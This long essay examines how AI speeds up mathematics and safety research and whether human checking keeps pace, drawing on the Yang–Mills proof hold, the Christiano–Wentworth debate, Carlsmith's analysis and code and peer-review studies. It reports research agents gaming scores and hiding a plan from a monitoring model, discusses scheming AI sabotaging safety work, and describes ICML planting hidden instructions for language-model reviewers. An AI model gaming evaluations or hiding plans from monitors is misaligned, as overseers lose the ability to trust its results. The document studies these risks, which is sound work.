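OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof became a test of slower publication. According to a company account that Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI's models wrote the proof on 9 September, and the company postponed release until it had formalised the proof in Lean, on 16 October. It announced the result on 26 October but gave the 1,147-page written proof only to a committee of five physicists. AGMAI objected at once. In a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, it argued that with the formalisation complete there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a meeting in London three days after the announcement criticised AI companies both for flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers and for keeping new results secret.

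The committee spent its first two weeks checking whether the Lean theorem matched what OpenAI had announced. On 10 November it said it was satisfied and published the code, although its members wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the longer proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On 25 November it released everything else.

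In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend a short, fixed hold because the check found real problems. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak", so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. OpenAI had also failed to credit earlier work properly. Douglas and colleagues compare the hold to arXiv's practice of keeping submissions for a few days while moderators look at them. But they concluded that the people who apply such a policy shouldn't also set it, and that they would delay nothing further until physicists had discussed one openly. They marked the remaining material as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of.

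A commenter on Woit's blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* replies that the comparison fails, because arXiv doesn't publish a paper's title and abstract while withholding the paper. Woit himself complains that a month of secrecy left experts unable to challenge OpenAI's claims, which he considers misleading. He still rejects the claim that the proof settles half of the prize problem. He is right about the secrecy, but his complaint is a stronger argument against announcing early than against checking first. If OpenAI had kept quiet until the committee finished, the public would have received the claim, the proof and the assessment together.

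The hold also lasted only until five experts had checked part of the work. Nobody waited until people understood the work, which might have taken years.

### How fast research could go if understanding stays

A rule that people must understand each result would still leave room for much faster research. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, and the researchers spend ten of them coming to understand the result well enough to explain and defend it. If AI does the other 40 weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 14 weeks. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.4 weeks. No tool that leaves the ten weeks alone can bring the total below ten, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold. In general, if understanding takes a share *u* of the time and AI speeds up everything else by a factor *k*, then

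$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{u + (1-u)/k} < \frac{1}{u}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of its work can't be divided among them.

| Share of time spent on understanding | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
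| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Researchers can't get past this limit by studying one result while AI works on the next. They still spend ten weeks on each project, so they finish at most five in the time one used to take. Hiring more researchers raises the total but not how much each can absorb. The limit rises only if researchers understand results faster. If better explanations cut the ten weeks to five, it rises to ten projects.

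A fivefold increase would be far larger than this year's rise of about a third in mathematics preprints, so a rule like this might hold back little research for now. But nobody has a good measurement of *u*, the share of a project's time that goes to understanding, and Weinreich's view implies that it is high. If people understand a proof mainly by finding it and writing it up, understanding might take up 80% of a project, and then AI could make research at most 25% faster. Much of the dispute between mathematicians who want to digest AI's results and those who want to avoid AI altogether is about how large *u* is.

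### The case against slowing down

Slowing research does the most serious harm to people who need the results. Suppose an AI system correctly finds that an existing drug would save 10,000 lives a year. If doctors wait six months for specialists to explain why it works, about 5,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Few patients would have wanted doctors to withhold general anaesthesia until somebody could explain it. But a good clinical trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. The objection therefore rules out requiring an explanation before use, but not requiring adequate checking, since using a wrong finding can also kill people.

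Delay usually does less harm in pure mathematics, though not always. One of the results OpenAI announced on 26 October is a claimed disproof of a hypothesis about how quickly any computer program can solve certain problems, and it could affect computational biology.

Competition also makes it hard to slow down. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result hours after Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released their own work on related equations. Buckmaster accused the company of taking up the problem after hearing of their research and copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. Whoever is right, a team that waits for its readers to catch up risks losing the credit. With Yang–Mills, Alpöge and Ethan Sussman were already posting their own attempt publicly, including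 tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Woit writes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours of the committee releasing OpenAI's Lean code, other groups began using AI agents to derive written accounts from it.

Mathematicians can weaken that race by refusing credit for rushed work, since they decide what earns a job or a prize in their field. They have much less influence over a company that wants publicity or investors.

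Limits on release also leave a company free to use its results internally. OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, which surprised its own mathematicians. The public had seen almost none of this work. AGMAI warned of a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. A cap on publication alone would make that worse, because outsiders would have fewer results to study while the company could keep building on all of them.

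Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objects to the ideal behind this position. He argues, in one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that mathematical understanding has always changed with its tools. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects a "village" of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. This is a good objection to requiring that one person understand everything, but it doesn't answer the medallists, who also describe understanding as a community's work and worry that the community won't have time for it.

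### Discovery, publication and use

Slowing research can mean finding fewer results, publishing them later or waiting longer before relying on them. The argument about sign-off gives little reason to slow discovery, because nobody has to sign off on a proof that stays in a company's files. The medallists' and Weinreich's concern for students is a better reason, and it would remain even if every sign-off were sound. Students learn by working on problems that a machine may now solve first.

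The argument for slowing research applies to publication when publishing a paper signals approval. A journal vouches for the papers it accepts, so it has reason to accept no more than its referees can judge. A preprint marked "unassessed" carries no such approval, and withholding it hides its errors from people who might find them. These preprints still compete for experts' time, but experts can ignore them more easily than an editor can ignore a submission.

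The argument best supports slowing the use of results, because verification debt begins when people rely on unchecked ones. A hospital, journal or company should not rely on a result until someone with the skill to judge it and the authority to reject it has examined it. The wait need only last as long as competent checking takes, which may be a day for a theorem with a clear formal statement. The rule would also cover results a company uses only internally, such as an AI-found training method for its next model. No referee would see the company's decision to use that method, but an evaluator embedded there might.

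## Is checking a result easier than finding it?

Waiting for a competent check causes little delay if checking a result is much quicker than finding it. Many people who are hopeful about supervising AI think checking usually is much quicker. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell a program is useful to them far more easily than they could write it. We already hand work to other people on this basis, so he thinks we could hand it to AI systems too.

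Computer scientists make this idea more precise with the class NP, the yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku. Solving one can mean trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid takes only 27 steps, one for each row, column and box. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and gives you the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

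John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied in 2022 that this comparison assumes its conclusion. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the comparison shows at most that checking is easier than finding *when checking is easy*. His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Such a program is easy to write, for instance one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it halts.

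Christiano didn't think this mattered much for delegation. If he asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he would send it back and ask for another. That works when whoever found the result can supply evidence for it. For example, it takes seconds to make a number of about 2,000 digits that is the product of exactly two primes. Nobody can practically confirm that property from the number alone, but anyone with a computer can confirm it if given the two primes. A formal proof is the same kind of evidence, which is why one independent checker needed only about three minutes to confirm a claim about infinitely many zeros of the zeta function.

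Reviewers can make checking easier by refusing work that comes without usable evidence. Many websites similarly let visitors format comments only in a small, restricted language, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. But a reviewer with this policy also rejects sound work that nobody knows how to make checkable.

### Confirming one flaw and ruling out all of them

Christiano's case is strongest for claims that something exists. He accepts that writing secure software is much easier than verifying that arbitrary software is secure, but confirming a security hole that has already been pointed out is usually easy. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People will struggle to find subtle bugs in a code base written entirely by a language model, but if a second model points out possible bugs, they can decide much more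 easily whether each one is real.

But a reviewer who confirms and fixes every reported bug still doesn't know that the code has no others. When the second model stops reporting problems, how much the reviewer learns depends on that model's ability and honesty. Wentworth is concerned with this situation, especially when somebody is trying to hide the flaw, because the reviewer has to rule out every place it could be hidden and the person hiding it needs only one. He argues that reviewing papers looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if an error in their own paper carried the same penalty, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a trick.

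How reliably reviewers need to catch flaws depends on what happens when they miss one. Suppose an AI system hides a flaw in each of ten pieces of work, and reviewers have an independent 30% chance of catching each flaw. They will catch at least one about 97% of the time, and can then stop trusting the system. But if a dangerous system's safeguards depend on a single piece of work, reviewers will miss a flaw in it 70% of the time, and there may be no second chance. Christiano's argument therefore fits long runs of work in which individual failures are tolerable, while Wentworth's fits single decisions that have to be right.

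They also disagreed about the evidence. Christiano had looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. He asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to confirm after someone points them out. Wentworth replied that we would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested that unreliable juries show people failing to recognise a bad argument even when a lawyer explains what is wrong with it, although juries can go wrong for other reasons. Before leaving the discussion, Christiano answered that people can still measure the difficulty by looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and by working in areas such as software, where someone can settle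 the argument by carrying out the attack. His proposal is more useful for research in general because it replaces a yes-or-no question with a measurement.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that this one disagreement accounts for most of the difference between their views of AI. He writes that if he assumed checking solutions is generally easy, his predictions would mostly match Christiano's. One reader objected that this misrepresents Christiano, who thinks it is hard to tell whether a job applicant will be any good.

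Even if Christiano is right that checking a result is easier than finding it, reviewers may still fall behind, because faster discovery doesn't give them more time to check. His argument also draws on everyday experience, which compares the effort of one person finding a result with that of another checking it. The same rule may not hold when AI does the finding.

Reviewers who could have done the work themselves can also check it by redoing it and comparing answers. So when a question has one right answer, checking that answer never has to take them more work than finding it. This method fails when an AI system produces something that no available reviewer could have produced.

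### What a check consists of

The type of finding affects how much evidence comes with a result and whether that evidence covers every way the result could be wrong. Who does the checking also matters.

| Type of finding | What a non-expert can establish | What an expert can establish | What a machine can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal statement with a proof | That independent checkers accepted it | Whether the statement says what the field meant | That the statement follows from its axioms |
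| Program with tests | Whether the features they use seem to work | Whether the tests cover what matters, and where flaws are likely | Whether the program passes the tests |
| Experiment that can be rerun | Whether a rerun gave the same answer | Whether the experiment measures what it should | Whether the same code and data give the same numbers |
| Empirical claim with possible hidden confounds | Little, beyond the authors' record and any replications | Which rival explanations the data exclude | Arithmetic slips, inconsistent figures and some known errors |
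| Conceptual or strategic argument | Whether it persuades them, which is weak evidence | Gaps, hidden assumptions and known objections | Whether the steps follow, for any part that someone can formalise |

A non-expert can check only some of what matters in a program. Wei points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check whether the site works. They can post a photograph and see it appear, but they can't see whether the site stores passwords safely, because nothing on the screen would look different. Wentworth raises the same problem about a contractor who delivers a large block of code. Formal methods could help, but he thinks that writing down exactly what the code should do is usually about as much work as writing the code. AI systems may now write much of the specification, but somebody still has to read it and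 agree with it.

Rerunning an experiment can confirm its result without confirming the explanation. Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method makes a language model more honest, but the model trained with that method also trained for twice as long as the one it was compared with. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same improvement, because the rerun repeats the same flawed comparison. An expert who notices the difference in training time can train both models for equally long and find out whether the method caused the improvement. A machine can run that comparison with little effort, but if nobody thinks of it, the claim will be accepted without that test.

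Experts also disagree a good deal about empirical papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two experiments by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. For example, if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on only 12 or 13 of those, they disagree on about 25 papers. Committees can disagree about which sound papers deserve a place without missing any errors, and NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line. Still, a single acceptance by experts who have a few hours is much weaker evidence that a paper is correct than a kernel's check is for a proof.

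Arguments about what to do, or how to think about a problem, can't be verified by a proof checker or by rerunning an experiment. AI safety research depends on many such arguments.

### Why safety research is the hard case

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) asks whether AI can take over research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It focuses on building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), Leike's term for AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith thinks people might build AI with this ability and still not get good research from it, because they can't tell good research from bad. The AI might appeal to its evaluators' biases or cheat on the evaluation, or the evaluators might have no idea how to judge the work.

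Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they ask whether some precise measurement improved. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but new data or formal methods keep correcting their judgments. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue, and they must decide before they can see the answer. This category depends on which tests are available, not on how deep the ideas are, so Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because experiments could test its predictions. Philosophy and forecasts about the distant future do count, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging them, since experts go on disagreeing for so long.

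He thinks much alignment research is normal science, and that researchers are unusually well placed to do it, since they can inspect and rerun AI models at the speed of computers. But some of it is conceptual, including identifying threats, choosing an overall strategy and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such an argument could fail because individual pieces of research contain systematic errors that nobody detects, or because people combine sound pieces badly. In the second case, for example, ten sound experiments might each show that a model is honest in one setting. A safety case that concludes from them that the model will be honest after its release could be wrong even though every experiment would give the same result if rerun.

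Carlsmith also explains why reviewers find it easier to rely on a colleague than on an AI system, even when the work is equally good. Evaluators consider both the output and the process that produced it. A detective believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one, and that reasoning fails if the suspect is a superintelligence. Someone who reviews a colleague's code usually has good reason to think the colleague wasn't hiding bugs on purpose. They may lack this reason with an AI system, so they need more assurance from the work itself. If the system is scheming, meaning it secretly works against its overseers, the check has to be strong enough to catch deliberate sabotage.

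Mistakes are also more serious in safety research. If AI-written work on making models more capable contains a bug, the training run fails and the team tries again, but Carlsmith notes that a team might not get another try after a mistake in a safety case.

Carlsmith is hopeful because he thinks AI could do the testable research first and use it to improve people's judgement of research that is harder to test. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people do better. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce the results with the system's help. These experiments would supply known answers in subjects where they are scarce. But researchers can only plant mistakes that they recognise as mistakes,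 and the most dangerous error in a safety strategy may be one that no expert has yet recognised. Carlsmith expects that reaching safe superintelligence will require conceptual advances that nobody can test beforehand, but he is cautiously optimistic that building the alignment MVP won't require them.

### Ten safety problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), written through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI on the most measurable kind of alignment research. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training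 on one GPU, and the models were small, with two to seven billion parameters.

The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five public benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the available room for improvement a method has used:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model behaves well on 40% of the test and the trained one on 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, even though the ordinary average is 60%. A separate program did the scoring. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability. They tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in simulated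 conversations run by an auditing tool called Petri.

The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten problems, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and implemented the ideas for them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the ideas covered, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

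Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and each figure for the agents is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about three points, the best score would be nearly eight points too high. That is far too little to explain the gap between 85% and 20%, but it could matter in closer cases.

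Someone could fairly conclude from such a score that the trained model behaves better on these tests and on similar ones the agents hadn't seen. The check on general ability is weaker evidence than it seems. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the check passed every one because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. If the methods had no effect on this ability, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because some of the ten share a starting model. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

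The score also doesn't measure performance on problems without benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training. The preprint's more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), omits the word "Reliably".

The people in this arrangement used their judgement mainly to choose the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses. That is a manageable amount of reading, whereas reviewing the 1,601 methods the agents proposed would take about 800 hours at half an hour each. The agents had to write a short paper on every method before seeing its result, so that a person could understand the method later and the agents couldn't change their explanation to suit the result.

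A second Claude Opus 4.8 looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might manipulate the scoring itself.

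They then used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising for Petri's audits, which the main experiments had used as an independent test, so the result is weaker evidence that the model would behave well outside those audits.

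### Two research questions without one

Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, questions that no benchmark could settle. The questions came from two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when tabular data has changed. They gave an agent each paper's central question, $3,000 in computing credits for the model, access to GPUs and, after an extension, six days. Then they asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

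The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired nearly every technical fault without help. They also supplied code to reproduce every result. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and then concluded that no usable signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". A machine could have rerun the code and confirmed every number in that paper, but this would not have tested whether the conclusion followed from the results.

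The grading shows how much work an expert check can take. The authors needed days for a review, and they could judge so confidently because they had already spent months on the same question. Most AI-produced research won't have a reviewer who has just finished the same project. These papers were bad enough that a less prepared expert might also have rejected them, but it would have been harder to confirm that a good paper was right.

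The agents could consult AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults the authors later found, such as hand-picked test cases. Neither agent's own reviewer recommended acceptance in any round of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the experiment. A more lenient outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

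Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that AI may be better at judging such research than at producing it, which would support Christiano. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The experiment suggests that the AI reviewers seldom approve flawed work (a low *f* in the earlier test for rubber-stamping), but it doesn't show how often they approve sound work (*s*). Running the same reviewers on the original authors' papers would help to measure *s*.

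Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, but couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Still, the same underlying model did well in the Anthropic study, where a program could score each attempt, and poorly in theirs, where it had to judge for itself whether the research was any good.

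Research inside AI companies falls somewhere between these conditions, and people there still intervene often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't show whether a researcher was correcting a mistake or just answering a question. Figures for OpenAI's whole research organisation suggest that people can't watch all of the work. By mid-August it was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for every day of human labour, so even researchers who did nothing but watch agents could give each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes.

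OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to measure success, but it excludes the tasks whose results are hardest to check. The published success rates therefore describe how agents perform when a person or program can tell whether they were right.

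## What reviewers do when there is too much to review

Software companies log every review, so code gives the best measurements of what people do when work arrives faster than they can read it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally look over before anyone merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It analyses the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

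The company reached its goal in the tenth month, ahead of its deadline. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
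| Pull requests opened per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The rest of the extra pull requests got no human review. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If the shares in the table apply to the growth in volume, the company now has about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had then, and about 99 of those 310 have no human review, nine times as many as before.

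Reviewers already approved about half of pull requests without comment before the surge, and a reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the code carefully. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers were approving more code each time.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers don't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. The AI-authored ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. People were also no less likely to review them. The comparison can't show whether reviewers became more lenient towards all code, though, because it only compares pull requests from the same month, when reviewers were under the same load.

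### What steady merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad code, or authors may have abandoned more of what their AI tools wrote.

Even a flat merge rate could result from either sound review or rubber-stamping. Suppose 13% of pull requests are flawed. Reviewers who approve 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones, like the careful reviewer in the earlier test, would merge about 85% overall. Reviewers who approve everything would also merge 85% if authors abandoned the other 15% for reasons unrelated to quality. About 3% of merged pull requests would be flawed with the careful reviewers, compared with 13% with the careless ones.

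Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are better evidence because they happen after the code is in use. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and reverts per developer grew more slowly (1.4 times) than pull requests per developer (1.8 times). But a team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of patching it. The measure also counts reverts without identifying the changes they undid, so it can't show whether silently approved code failed more often.

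He and colleagues also looked for patches. People who opened AI-authored pull requests opened more bug fixes in the following week, but their new-feature pull requests rose by nearly as much, so they seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage to maintainability.

Another possibility is that the AI reviewers catch most of the flaws, in which case the code would be sound and the silent human approvals would add nothing to it. To find out, the company could plant known bugs, have senior engineers re-examine a random sample of silently approved changes, or trace each outage to the change that caused it and check how people had reviewed it. The study has no data of this kind, so it can't measure how often reviewers approve sound work (*s*) or flawed work (*f*). It does show that sign-off left far less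 evidence of judgement. The results come from a single company that pressed for output and didn't limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues expect smaller productivity gains elsewhere.

### AI-written code in public projects

Open-source projects depend largely on volunteers, who can ignore a contribution. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 61% got no review. AI systems were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest.

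The contrast is much smaller when these figures are compared with those for human work in the same projects. There, 29% of the agents' pull requests got no review, compared with 35% of people's. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones, but the kind of participation differed. People reviewed without any AI involvement in 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests, compared with 25% of the reviewed human ones. About a quarter of the comments people left on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human work.

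Someone might give an instruction like that after reading the code closely or instead of doing so. Duma and colleagues also count remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so their category probably overstates how much people evaluated.

When people do review AI-written code, they don't seem to rush. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, but respondents reported using largely the same range of checks on both.

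### Peer review under load

Scientific journals had trouble finding reviewers long before AI could write papers. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of review invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Papers now arrive faster. Nee and colleagues report that arXiv received 230,322 submissions between January and August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. In mathematics, the number of authors with at least ten submissions in those eight months rose 170%. They were still only about one author in 200, but each creates work for many reviewers and has only one person's time to review in return.

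Fully automated research could increase reviewers' workload much faster. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If three reviewers each spent four hours on every paper, reviewing them all would take 1,200 hours.

Machine-learning conferences are already under more strain than most journals. NeurIPS had about 21,600 valid submissions and 20,500 reviewers in 2025. At four reviews per paper, each reviewer would get about four papers, which is manageable if the reviewers are willing and competent. ICML received about 24,000 submissions for 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before, and requires many authors to review other papers so that it has enough reviewers.

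This requirement produces reviews, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers read the papers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of these author-reviewers had broken rules on language models that they had explicitly agreed to follow. The organisers had hidden instructions in the submitted papers that made a language model include telltale phrases in any review it wrote, and a person verified every flagged case. This method identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

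Reviewers who pasted a paper into a language model and submitted the output were rubber-stamping in a strict sense, because their signatures added no information to the model's verdict. The count of 506 reviewers is a minimum, since the trap couldn't catch anyone who rewrote the model's text or noticed the hidden instruction.

Estimates of the total are higher but less certain. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially written or modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, as one would expect if reviewers use AI when they run out of time. In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, though no detector is perfect. ICLR requires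 reviewers who use a language model to disclose it and holds them responsible for what it writes.

ICML had two policies for reviewers in 2026, one banning language models and one allowing limited use. Its *LLM Policy* describes using randomisation partly to compare their outcomes. The comparison could show whether AI help changes scores or decisions, but the organisers would also need to know which papers were flawed to tell which group made better decisions.

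### What referees miss

In the 1990s, the emergency physician William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious medical paper with ten major errors and thirteen minor ones and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. About 200 responded. On average they missed two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Yet only 15 recommended accepting the paper.

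That puts *f* at around 7%, so reviewers rejected the paper far more reliably than they noticed its individual errors. A referee needs to find only one serious flaw to reject a paper, and this one had ten, which made it unusually easy to reject. A referee who misses two-thirds of major errors would probably approve a paper with a single one much more often. The experiment also included no sound paper, so nobody can calculate *s* from it.

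Newer evidence suggests that reviewers still skip simple checks. The detection company GPTZero scanned about 4,800 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and reported more than 100 invented references across about 50 of them, or roughly 1%. An invented reference doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but any of a paper's several reviewers could have caught it in a minute by looking it up.

Authors also miss errors. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials in which a Google tool checked papers for the conferences STOC and ICML. Among participating authors of theory papers, 35.4% found gaps that took over an hour to fix. They already had good reason to check their proofs and knew them better than a referee would.

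Expert reviewers also rarely notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two human reviewers raised the same criticism only 3.4% of the time. Some of this is because reviewers have different interests. But if two reviewers find almost entirely different problems, a third would probably find more, so the paper is likely to be published with problems that nobody has raised.

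AI reviewers can help. The scientists judged that 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But AI reviewers repeated one another 20.9% of the time, so replacing a panel of people with several AI systems would lose much of the panel's variety. The AAAI conference gave each paper in its 2026 pilot an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 49.4% of respondents to its survey thought the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

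Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. This is mild evidence that reviewers don't simply defer to AI, at least when they know that a review comes from AI. But people may not notice when a review sways them, and ignoring correct criticism would also be poor judgement.

### How much time people spend checking

Scientists who use AI say they check its output. Achim cites a 2026 survey by Mihai Codreanu, Alex Imas and colleagues, in which 46% of scientists who reported saving time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking what it produced. The other 54% spent a quarter or less, or gave no figure. The survey relies on people's own estimates and leaves out scientists who saved no time, perhaps because checking took all of it.

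Office workers report a larger time burden. Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* cites a survey which found that workers saved about 11 hours a week with AI but spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. The six-hour figure therefore includes repairs as well as checks.

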